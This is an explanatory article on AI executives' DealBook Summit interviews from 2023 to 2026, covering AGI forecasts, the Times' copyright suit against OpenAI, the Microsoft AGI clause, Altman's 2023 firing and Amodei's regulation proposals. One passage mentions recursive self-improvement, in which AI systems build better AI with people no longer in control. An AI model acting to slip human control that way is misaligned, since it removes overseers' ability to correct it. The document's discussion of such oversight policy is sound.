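# AI leaders interviewed at the New York Times DealBook Summit

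## The DealBook Summit and who spoke there about AI

The DealBook Summit is an annual conference in New York at which Andrew Ross Sorkin, a journalist at The New York Times, interviews business and political leaders on stage. Between 2023 and 2026 the guests included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia, along with Elon Musk, who has his own AI business. They discussed when machines would match human minds, whether investors would recover the enormous sums going into AI, and one another. Sorkin returns every year, as do some of the guests, so readers can compare what they said with what happened next.

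Sorkin started DealBook at the Times in 2001, before the summit existed, as an email newsletter about corporate deals. *Sorkin looks back at DealBook's founding as it turns 25* (Roush, 2026) reprints his memory of the first weeks, when an assistant to the head of a very large company called to ask whether the Times could fax the newsletter over each morning. Sorkin says the financial crisis changed the readership. Chief executives began to think like politicians, politicians had to learn business, and Congress, the White House and regulators started reading. The summit draws its guests from the same mix of business and government.

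The Milken Institute's speaker biography, *Andrew Ross Sorkin*, describes Sorkin as a Times journalist, DealBook's editor at large, co-anchor of the CNBC morning program *Squawk Box*, and author of books on the crashes of 1929 and 2008. The World Economic Forum's *Andrew R. Sorkin* adds that he won an Emmy for a live interview.

The summit dates from about 2011, according to 凤凰网's *他兴冲冲宣布重磅嘉宾阵容，马斯克：我那会儿在中国* (2026), a preview that the Chinese news portal Phoenix ran the day before the latest summit. On the main stage, Sorkin usually interviews one guest at a time in front of an audience. Smaller groups, which the Times calls task forces, meet privately elsewhere in the building. Other Times journalists moderate panels, and the paper publishes some of these too. The New York Times' *The New Rules for Leadership* (2025), for example, is a recording of the columnist David Brooks with six chief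 executives, including those of PayPal and the drug maker GSK. The Times films the stage sessions and releases them as videos and as a podcast. In 2025 the podcast began the day after the event, according to The New York Times' *Inside This Year's Dealbook Summit* (2025).

The summit's interviews had a reputation before AI became their main subject. A memorable guest in 2022 was Sam Bankman-Fried, who appeared just after his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed. *New york times dealbook summit elon musk bob iger david zaslav* (Kastrenakes and Sato, 2023), a live page from the following year's event, called the interview "disastrous" for Bankman-Fried.

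### The AI interviews, 2023 to 2026

Two terms come up often in these conversations. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is roughly AI that matches people across most mental work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the ablest people in nearly every field. Neither has an agreed test, and speakers use different standards. The Times' notes to its interview *Sam Altman on the Future of A.I. and Society* (2024) define AGI more strictly, as "a machine that can do anything the human brain can do". A system that could do the work of most lawyers and programmers, but could not pick up an unfamiliar trade the way an apprentice does, would count as AGI under the first definition but not the second, so a forecast of AGI means little without the forecaster's definition.

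The table lists the interviews that matter here. Some of these guests came to talk mainly about other things.

| Date | Speaker | Role at the time | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 November 2023 | Elon Musk | Chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX, owner of X, founder of xAI | Advertisers leaving X; OpenAI and the risks of AI |
| 29 November 2023 | Jensen Huang | Chief executive of Nvidia | AI chips and their supply; AGI |
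| 4 December 2024 | Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | ChatGPT and the prospects of AGI |
| 4 December 2024 | Sundar Pichai | Chief executive of Google and its parent, Alphabet | Google's place in AI; the pace of progress |
| 4 December 2024 | Jeff Bezos | Founder and executive chairman of Amazon, founder of Blue Origin | His companies and politics, with AI a smaller part |
| 3 December 2025 | Dario Amodei | Chief executive of Anthropic | Job losses and social change from AI; spending on it |
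| 3 December 2025 | Alex Karp | Chief executive of Palantir | Leadership and plain speaking |
| 18 November 2026 | Sam Altman and Greg Brockman | Chief executive and president of OpenAI | Huang's departure from Nvidia; talk of a bubble; a stock market listing |
| 18 November 2026 | Elon Musk, by video from China | Chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX | Spending on the US midterm elections; his companies |
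| November 2026 | Palmer Luckey | Founder of Anduril, a maker of military technology | Defense contractors' influence in Washington |

*CEOs are making the business case for AI* (Brady, 2025) is the source for Karp's appearance at the 2025 summit. Fortune editor Diane Brady wrote the newsletter after a day in the audience. The summit was held at Jazz at Lincoln Center, the concert hall that also hosted it in 2024. Karp's company, Palantir, sells data and AI software to governments and companies, but the remarks Brady picked out were about executives who lose credibility by never giving a real opinion.

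The 2026 program also included guests from outside AI. Phoenix's preview named Vice President JD Vance and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, among the people Sorkin had announced. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, spoke earlier on the same stage as Altman and Brockman (Constantin, 2026, *‘Hard to imagine the AI industry without Jensen’*). The New York politician Zohran Mamdani also appeared. Luckey was the military-technology executive on the program, and Sorkin raised with him a retired master sergeant's complaint about wealthy contractors buying their way into the Pentagon.

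Musk took part from Shenzhen, where he was attending the APEC summit of Pacific leaders. He gave video interviews to two American conferences in quick succession, and *马斯克“深圳行”连线两场峰会，透露访华新行程、多项业务进展* (胡, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, combines them without identifying which remarks he made to Sorkin. Musk did discuss the midterms in the DealBook interview. *Elon Musk Regrets Spending Nearly $500 Million Backing Republicans* (Katz, 2026) reports that he felt "pretty foolish" about the money after the party's losses.

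Many of these people are both partners and rivals. Musk helped Altman and Brockman found OpenAI and later sued them. Amodei worked there before starting Anthropic, now its closest rival. Nvidia's chips run OpenAI's models, and Nvidia put $30 billion into OpenAI in 2026. Although Musk had publicly attacked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, Anthropic has agreements to spend up to $120.5 billion on compute (the chips and data centers that train and run AI models) from his company SpaceX. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) took that figure from Anthropic's filings with the US securities regulator. The total could be lower, because Musk described the contracts in November as short ones that either side can end. Losing them would still reduce SpaceX's income significantly. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that SpaceX earns more than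 half its money by renting compute to those two companies.

When one of these executives praises or condemns another on stage, the other may be a supplier, customer, shareholder or defendant, and is sometimes several of these at once.

### The Times' lawsuit, and copyright on stage

The Times, which hosts the summit, has a stake as well. In December 2023, about a month after Sorkin interviewed Musk and Huang, it sued OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest early backer, alleging that the companies had trained their models on millions of its articles. At both of Altman's later appearances, his interviewer worked for a company that was suing OpenAI.

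Copyright came up on stage both before and after that filing. According to reporters who covered the 2023 interview, Musk said that AI models all train on copyrighted work, whatever their makers claim, and that the courts would rule too late for it to matter. According to press accounts of the 2024 interview, Altman defended the principle that AI may learn from published work but accepted that creators need new ways of being paid. Both statements are paraphrased here. Musk was talking about an industry in which OpenAI was a competitor, and he risked little by accusing it of lying about training data, although his own company was training models too. Altman was talking about a live case. American courts generally let one side use the other side's public statements against it, so a defendant's chief executive has good reason to avoid particulars when discussing the principles.

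The case turns on fair use, the doctrine in US law that permits some copying without the owner's consent. A judge weighs the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much was copied, and the effect on the market for the original. OpenAI and Microsoft say that training a model is fair use. The Times has found its most useful evidence on the fourth factor. *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes internal records in which Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, wrote that publishers faced an "existential threat" from AI products that were "largely substitutive". If readers take the chatbot's answer in place of the article, the publisher loses a sale, which is the kind of harm a judge considers under the fourth factor. Turley's message doesn't measure any lost sales, but it makes it awkward for OpenAI to argue that its product doesn't harm the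 market for journalism.

In September 2026 the Trump administration sided with OpenAI against the New York Times, according to AFP's *US government sides with OpenAI in New York Times copyright lawsuit* (2026). Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case* reports that the Justice Department told the judge, who is free to disagree, that training on copyrighted texts should not expose developers to broad liability. Microsoft asked for a ruling in its favor the same month. In October the news organizations urged the judge not to grant one, and warned that the technology companies want a world in which they can copy whole articles freely, according to Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*.

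At the start of November 2026, publishers with claims over 10.8 million works were still waiting for summary judgment, a decision that a judge makes without a trial when the facts that matter are not in dispute (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). Several of the outside briefs that OpenAI quoted argue against market dilution, the theory that a large volume of machine-written text can damage the market for human writing even if no single output copies anything.

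Musk was right that the courts would be slow, as nearly three years passed without a ruling on the central point. It is much less clear whether a ruling would now come too late to matter, because publishers' power to charge for their archives depends heavily on it. If training is fair use, an AI company needs no license to train on an article it has lawfully obtained, so it will pay less for one, or nothing.

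None of this shows whether Sorkin went easy or hard on anyone. As host, he faces pressure in both directions, because the Times would gain from a damaging admission by Altman, but the summit needs people like Altman to keep accepting the invitation. In the anniversary note that Roush reprints, Sorkin describes DealBook's aim as telling it like it is "without taking sides" and "with empathy". Guests could reasonably find that reassuring, though readers might want to know which follow-up questions it rules out.

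### How far to trust an answer given on stage

In a live interview, people can say things that their press offices would have cut. Musk, for example, did not have to express regret about the midterms, and doing so made neither him nor the party he had funded look good. Remarks like this, which go against the speaker's own interest, deserve more weight than the rest.

Speakers can still prepare their answers for an unscripted interview, though. Huang had resigned from Nvidia six days before the 2026 summit, and Sorkin's audience wanted to know whether Altman thought Huang should return. On Wednesday Altman declined to give a view, as he had two days earlier at an event run by the news outlet Semafor. The refusal was by then a settled position, and a sensible one because his company relies on Nvidia's chips and money. Altman also said that valuations might go up and down but that the overall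 trend would be strong. Anthropic was due to price its shares for the stock market that day, and Altman said in the same session that OpenAI would list its own at some point. He may well believe his forecast, but he would have had good reason to make it even if he did not.

Luckey was the most candid about his own financial interest. "Palmer makes weapons. Maybe we should keep that in mind," he told Sorkin, according to *NYT Columnist Thought He Had a Tough Question for This Military Tech* (Vespa, 2026). He argued that officials should listen to interested parties but discount what they hear, which is also a fair rule for reading the AI executives.

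Press accounts of the summit distort the interviews more through selection than through transcription errors. Vespa's column for the conservative site Townhall quotes Luckey's answer twice. In one version the critics would shut industry people in another room and "never listen to them"; in the other, "never talk to them". The difference is harmless, but it occurs within a single short article about a filmed interview. The 2023 summit is famous for Musk's obscene message to advertisers, which made the headline on the live page by Kastrenakes and Sato, and far fewer people remember that the same conversation covered AI. Brady's newsletter gave Amodei's whole 2025 interview one sentence, on job losses, under the heading "Stop talking about AI bubbles", and left out his comments on the risks some AI companies were taking with their spending.

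Repeat interviews make up for some of this. Brady noted that when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was confronted in 2025 with his earlier worries about President Trump's approach to trade, he said that his thinking on tariffs "had evolved". Musk and Altman have each returned to Sorkin's stage after an earlier interview about AI, and those recordings can still be played.

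## When AGI would arrive and how much it would matter

Four guests made forecasts in their interviews with Sorkin that later events can test. In 2023 Elon Musk predicted AGI in less than three years, and Jensen Huang predicted it in five. In 2024 Sam Altman said AGI would arrive sooner and matter less than most people think, while Sundar Pichai gave no date for AGI and said progress was about to get harder. Musk's deadline passed on 29 November 2026, and Huang's is two years away.

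### Four forecasts and their definitions

Sorkin reminded Musk that he had admitted to overstating how quickly things happen, then asked him when AGI would arrive. Musk asked whether he meant AI "smarter than the smartest human at anything", and Sorkin agreed. In Rev's (2023) transcript, Musk then said that AI able to write a novel as good as J.K. Rowling's, "or discover new physics, or invent new technology", was less than three years away. His estimate did not cover a "higher bar", AI smarter than all of humanity working with its computers. He gave little argument for the date beyond his sense that the technology was "coming pretty fast".

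Huang had been on the same stage earlier that day. Sorkin asked him whether AGI would come within ten years, and Huang said it depended on the definition. Hermiston Herald's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says AGI will be here in 5 years* gives his definition most fully, as software that can take "a whole bunch of tests" of basic intelligence and get results "fairly competitive to a normal human". He expected such software within five years. He thought progress was fast but said AI could not yet do the multi-step reasoning that people are good at, according to Business Insider India's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says artificial general intelligence will be achieved* (2023).

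The New York Times' *Musk’s Bombshell Warning to Advertisers, and Other Summit Highlights* (2023), from the host's own newsletter, reported instead that Huang put AGI at least a decade away. It doesn't quote him, while the other two reports do, so five years is the safer figure. The decade may have come from Sorkin's question.

In 2024, Altman's forecast was more about AGI's consequences than its date. He said that AGI could arrive and the world would go on in mostly the same way, with faster growth, followed by a "long continuation" from AGI to superintelligence. He expected many of the safety concerns that OpenAI had raised to come during that later period. Because there is "a lot of inertia in society", he said, not much might change in the first couple of years, "and then maybe a lot changes". Marketing AI Institute's *AI's Top Leaders Share Bold Visions at This Year's DealBook Summit*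 adds that he expected the eventual disruption to be more intense than people think. The remarks that reporters quoted don't define AGI, but OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

Pichai was addressing a question that preoccupied the industry that winter, whether AI had hit a "wall" where larger models would stop getting much better. "The low-hanging fruit is gone," he said, and "the hill is steeper." Shteriova (2024) reports in *Google CEO* that he did not "fully subscribe to the wall notion" but thought companies would need deeper breakthroughs. Altman flatly denied there was a wall.

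Musk and Huang disagreed by more than the two years between their forecasts, because they were predicting different machines. Huang gave five years for a machine that could keep up with an ordinary person on tests, while Musk gave three for one that could match the best novelist or physicist alive. Had Sorkin asked Huang about Musk's machine, Huang would presumably have given a much longer estimate than five years.

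### Musk's three criteria

Musk joined his examples with "or", so on a literal reading any one of them is enough.

The novel is the one that AI has come least close to. The best evidence on AI fiction concerns short passages. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), graduates of creative writing programs competed with AI models at imitating 50 award-winning authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. Expert readers strongly preferred the human versions when the models had only a prompt. After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on an author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI versions. The result is impressive as a test of style, but the shortest Harry Potter book is more than 150 times as long as those excerpts, and plot, character and pacing have to hold up throughout.

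Musk has a better case on "new physics". In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Physicists had used the theory for decades without such a proof. Dan Kagan-Kans's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (November 2026) reports that a committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. In Douglas, Gross and colleagues' *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026), the committee complained that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which the proof rests. A larger problem for Musk's forecast is that the proof gives known physics a rigorous mathematical basis but contains no new law, particle or effect that an experiment could look for.

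Musk's general claim about AI outdoing the smartest human holds up best in mathematics, which he didn't mention. Also in October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), the result also settles two other central conjectures of analysis in every dimension. One of them is the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room is needed to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had proved its three-dimensional case only in 2025. The Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open question about prime numbers, was proved with AI in November. On 2 December, three days after Musk's deadline, Anthropic posted Claude's solution to the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces (*Matemáticas y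 sus fronteras*, December 2026, *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*).

Whether AI meets Musk's criterion, "invent new technology", depends on how much human help it may have. Huang told the same audience in 2023 that Nvidia could not design its chips without AI, so if assistance counts, AI had already met the criterion when Musk set it. AI does worse on its own. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2% (Epoch AI, October 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*).

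So Musk was right if one superhuman field is enough, but wrong if he meant AI that beats the best people at whatever they do. His words allow both readings. It was still a good forecast by the standard of his record on deadlines, since many people in 2023 would have expected machines to take much longer than three years to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. A few minutes later he made a looser forecast, that "digital God" would arrive before the copyright rulings, which has not yet been proved wrong.

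### Huang's tests, and his later announcements

Huang's forecast for 2028 is already close to true if the tests are exams. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, January 2025) introduced a benchmark of very hard questions from many academic disciplines, on which the best model then scored 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The two scores are not strictly comparable because Fable 5.2 could use tools, but a "normal human" would get almost none of the questions right with or without tools. The autumn's proofs consist of the multi-step reasoning that Huang found missing in 2023.

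Exams may be the wrong tests, though. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (Kahn, 2026) describes two attempts to measure general intelligence as psychologists do, by splitting it into ten abilities. In 2025, a team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety scored OpenAI's GPT-5, now an old model, at 57% of the way to a well-educated adult. A Google DeepMind team proposed in March 2026 that AI should count as AGI only when it at least matches the median person on all ten abilities. The DeepMind researchers called current models "jagged", meaning far better than most people at mathematics or recall but far worse at learning from experience or keeping long-term memories. Because this standard covers all ten abilities, a model that passes every exam in Huang's "whole bunch" can still fall short of it on a single ability.

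Huang has changed the test several times. At a Stanford economics conference in 2024, he said AI might pass every test that people take, including specialist medical exams, in as little as five years (SIEPR's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang*). That is a much higher bar than being competitive with a normal person, but he gave nearly the same schedule. In March 2026, the podcaster Lex Fridman proposed a different test, an AI that could start and grow a technology company worth $1 billion, and asked whether it was five to 20 years away. "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI," Huang replied. He pointed out that Fridman hadn't required the company to stay valuable. Kahn notes that Huang also put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at "zero percent".

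In September 2026, Huang announced AGI again, in a post on X that didn't define the term, after OpenAI unveiled its GPT-6 Astra model. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, counts two earlier declarations. Huang's post credited the 100,000 Nvidia chips that had trained the model, and Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, mentions 400,000 more on the way. The AI critic Gary Marcus asked whether a man who sells the chips has a financial incentive to declare AGI. Gil Luria, a technology analyst, told Roytburg that the billion-dollar company remained "a hypothetical" until a person or an agent built one.

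Huang would have a stronger case that AGI has arrived if he had kept the definition he gave Sorkin in 2023, because exam results support that claim fairly well. There is still no example of AI meeting the definition he accepted from Fridman.

### Pichai's steeper hill

AI development did not slow down after Pichai spoke, though some outlets turned his remarks into a forecast of stagnation. OODA Loop's *Google CEO* ran under a headline saying that AI development was "finally slowing down". The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, three months before his remarks (Epoch AI data insight, September 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174, five points above the previous best and ahead of the trend (Epoch AI, November 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

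Progress can become harder without slowing down if companies work harder, and the AI companies have been working very hard. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. It attributed the above-trend score of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and organizational investment (Decrypt, October 2026, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). This fits well with what Pichai said about effort. He also expected models to improve in 2025 at reasoning and at completing a sequence of steps reliably, according to MediaPost's *Google, OpenAI Chiefs Tout AI Innovations Next Year, Albeit More Difficult*, and much of the progress came in those areas.

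### Did Altman lower the bar?

In response to Altman's interview, Heath argued in *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI* that OpenAI's leaders now used "superintelligence" for what they had previously called AGI, and "AGI" for something less grand. In 2023 the company had written that AGI could "elevate humanity". Beebom's *Sam Altman Downplays AGI Risks; Now Warns About Superintelligence* called the change a "flip-flop", since OpenAI had also warned in 2023 that AGI would bring serious risks.

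Heath suggested that OpenAI had a motive to declare AGI early, since doing so could get it out of an expensive partnership with Microsoft. Their contract gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's technology only until AGI arrived. Altman seems to have made his remark in reply to a question about that deal, judging by Video Highlight's *The Next Frontier*, an automated summary of the recording.

The best reply is in the contract's definition of AGI. About three weeks after the interview, The Information reported that a 2023 agreement defined it as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits for OpenAI's early investors. OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, as The Decoder noted at the time, so Altman could not have met that threshold by talking modestly about AGI in an interview. A source also told The Information that Microsoft would have access to whatever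 OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. Altman expected little change because he thought adoption would be slow, which is compatible with a high bar for AGI. Even powerful technologies can take a long time to adopt, as electric motors did when companies spent decades reorganizing factories around them.

The reply doesn't fully answer the charge. The reported wording required only the *ability* to generate the profits, which is open to argument, and a company can use a threat in negotiations even if it can't carry it out. Altman's picture is also hard to reconcile with the charter, because if machines outperformed people at most valuable work, employers would have a strong reason to adopt them quickly.

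The clause's later history is evidence against the simplest version of the motive. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause from July 2019, when OpenAI said it would license "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. They published no criteria and named no experts, which The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* criticized. By then Altman was calling the term "hugely overloaded", according to The Verge's *OpenAI has an AGI problem*.

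The clause lasted six more months. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, it pays Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its license through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive. OpenAI negotiated these looser terms without declaring AGI. The clause may still have helped it in the negotiations, but it isn't clear from the public record whether Altman had that in mind in 2024.

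### Has it mattered?

The economic figures support Altman so far. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that building data centers has raised US GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the money goes on imports. Adding the effect of the stock market boom brings the total to about 0.6%. He calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (November 2026) reports that output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of its range over the past two years. If AI were already doing a large part of people's work, output per hour should be one of the first figures to rise sharply.

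Investors do not seem to expect a jump soon either. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that their expectations should show up in real interest rates, the return on safe bonds after inflation. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which pushes rates up. His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of growth adds about a point to real rates, so the growth of 10% or more that some AI executives talk about would mean real rates near 10%. Real rates have risen three to four points since 2021, and Halperin attributes part of that to spending on data centers, but they are still far below 10%.

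Roytburg also cites the MIT economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term Treasury yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average around major model releases. Halperin interprets this as a sign that investors were disappointed. The drop could also partly reflect fear, since nervous investors buy Treasuries, which pushes yields down.

All this supports Altman's claim only if AGI is here. If Huang was right in September and GPT-6 Astra is AGI, then Altman was right too, at least for the first few months, since AGI arrived and Nvidia's shares fell 2%. If Astra is not AGI, the modest GDP figures come from before AGI, and his forecast about the world after it remains untested. The figures still support his reasoning about inertia, because AI that can prove the Riemann hypothesis has barely changed productivity.

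The part about safety has held up less well. Altman told Axios (2026) in September that the next models would be "sobering for everybody", and OpenAI had not declared AGI by then. Either AGI had arrived without an announcement, or the safety worries came earlier than predicted.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

In November, Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder who helped popularize the term AGI, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65% (Digg, November 2026, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*). Kahn quotes his definition from the year before, an agent that can do "the kinds of cognitive things that people can typically do". Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years but defines it more strictly, as the full range of human cognitive abilities. One test he has proposed is whether a system that knows only what physicists knew in 1911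 could derive general relativity (The Free Press Journal, October 2026, *'It's Soon'*).

The Forecasting Research Institute polled AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records at forecasting world events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports forecast dates more than 20 years away for a milestone stricter than most definitions of AGI.

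| Forecaster | What has to exist | When |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, November 2023 | AI that writes a novel as good as Rowling's, discovers new physics or invents new technology | Before the end of November 2026 |
| Huang, November 2023 | AI "fairly competitive" with a normal person on tests of basic intelligence | By November 2028 |
| Legg, November 2026 | AI that can do what people can typically do with their minds | 65% chance before 2028 |
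| Hassabis, October 2026 | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if this century |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | Median 2047, if this century |

Legg's forecast differs from the panel's mostly because they use different definitions. A system could do what a typical person can do and still be worse than a very good tax lawyer. The panel's milestone requires it to beat very good practitioners in every such occupation, so slow progress in one profession could delay the date for years. Definitions explain less of the gap between Hassabis and the panel. Someone who could derive general relativity from the physics of 1911 would be far beyond the 90th percentile of physicists, yet Hassabis expects AGI about two decades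 before the panel expects its milestone. They disagree about how fast and how evenly AI will improve. The panel answered in April and May, before the autumn's proofs, and some of its members' views may now be closer to his.

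## Whether rival AI companies can be trusted

If Hassabis's dates for AGI are even roughly right, a few companies will decide within three years how carefully to build it. Their chief executives have been judging one another at the DealBook Summit since 2023, usually as competitors and sometimes as opponents in a lawsuit.

### Musk on the firing of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board fired Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. He got his job back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board, including Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had publicly regretted his vote almost at once.

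Musk had helped recruit Sutskever to OpenAI. About a week after Altman's return, Musk told Sorkin that he had "mixed feelings" about Altman but trusted Sutskever's conscience, so he doubted that Altman had been fired for a trivial reason. He guessed that OpenAI had found something dangerous. Many others guessed the same, because Reuters had just reported that OpenAI researchers had written to the board about a powerful discovery linked to a project called Q*.

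Later evidence points to a dispute about honesty instead. OpenAI's board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the episode. In March 2024 the company published a summary, but never the full review. The summary said the firing followed a breakdown in trust and "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security". It is limited evidence by itself because OpenAI paid for the review, but Sutskever gave a compatible account under oath in October 2025, when Musk's lawyers questioned him for the lawsuit against OpenAI. He had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Much of his material came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and he admitted that he had not checked all of it. OpenAI developed Q* into o1, a reasoning model it put on sale in September 2024.

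Safety was still indirectly involved in Altman's firing. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The board's job was to stop the company if its work became dangerous, which it could not do if the chief executive misinformed it. So the absence of a specific safety scare is less reassuring than OpenAI's summary suggested. Musk seems to have been right that the board had a serious reason, even if he was wrong about a dangerous discovery.

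Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, as did Jan Leike, who ran its research on controlling future superhuman systems. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) quoted Leike's complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", which he wrote as he left. Two years later, Fortune (2026) asked whether Altman's talk of safety was "a convenient pose", used first to get early money from Musk and later to retain researchers and fend off regulators.

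Musk had his own reasons for raising doubts. He had founded xAI, a competitor, that summer, and he sued OpenAI three months after the interview. But whatever his motives or Altman's, the most useful lesson of the crisis is that OpenAI's staff and Microsoft could overrule its nonprofit board. The board had the power to dismiss the chief executive so that somebody could put safety ahead of profit. The first time it used that power, they reversed the decision in less than a week.

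### Altman on Musk's political power

By December 2024 Musk had political power he could abuse. He had spent heavily to elect Donald Trump and was about to run the Department of Government Efficiency, a White House effort to cut federal spending and staff. Days before Altman's interview, Musk had asked a court to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit business. Sorkin raised Musk's power with Altman, and Keegan's *Sam Altman denies OpenAI’s Microsoft deal is falling apart, teases product launches* lists "Elon Musk's new political influence" among the interview's topics. Altman said it would be "profoundly un-American" to use political power to hurt competitors. He didn't think Musk would do it, or that people would tolerate it if he did.

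In February 2025, Musk led a group that offered $97.4 billion for the assets of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. Altman refused on X and offered to buy Twitter for a tenth as much, and OpenAI's board formally rejected the bid four days later. The offer was still a nuisance because OpenAI was working out how much its new for-profit company owed the nonprofit, and Musk had put a high price on the nonprofit's assets.

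The better test came in May, when The Wall Street Journal reported that Musk, while still a government adviser, had tried to get xAI into a deal for OpenAI and its partners to build a huge data center in Abu Dhabi. According to the Journal, he told executives of the Emirati AI company G42 that Trump would not approve the plan unless it included xAI. If that account is right, Musk did what Altman had said he wouldn't. The White House approved the deal without xAI, so Altman's second prediction held up better than his first. But a single refusal is weak evidence for it, and Musk fell out with Trump within weeks, so it is hard to know what would have happened had they stayed close.

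In his lawsuit, Musk argued that Altman and Brockman had taken his donations for a charity and then turned the charity into a business. In May 2026 a jury in Oakland found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding. OpenAI won, but the verdict did not settle whether the two men had broken a promise to him.

It is hard to believe that Altman's confidence in 2024 was entirely sincere. He was speaking about Elon Musk, who was suing him and would soon have an office near the president's. Saying publicly that he expected Musk to behave well did Altman no harm, and it made bad behavior more damaging to Musk.

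### Amodei and the charge of self-interest

By the 2025 summit, Amodei was the industry's best-known advocate of regulation. That June he had publicly opposed an attempt in Congress to stop states from regulating AI. *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*, a Sources newsletter written from the event, describes him spending much of the interview contrasting Anthropic with a competitor he did not name.

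In October 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture, or getting the government to write rules in its favor. In a written statement that month, Amodei pointed out that SB 53, a California safety law Anthropic had supported, placed its main duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. This is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic wanted to crush startups, but a weaker one to a rival of Anthropic's size, which might find the rules more expensive because it had done less to prepare for them.

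Amodei's proposals had grown much more demanding by November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he asked for a federal law requiring risk assessments and outside testing, and placing independent evaluators inside the AI labs. The government could block training runs it judged too risky. A lab with a much stronger new model would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. He wanted to prevent recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with people no longer in control, but he opposed a general pause.

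The parts of the plan that would hurt Anthropic are the best evidence against the charge of regulatory capture. A company seeking protection would normally want one lenient federal law that overrides state laws, and a rule that shields companies from lawsuits if they comply. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei rejecting both. He wrote that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that compliance "should not protect AI companies from liability". The waiting period would also hold back whichever company was ahead, giving competitors two or three months to catch up, and in November Anthropic was ahead on some measures.

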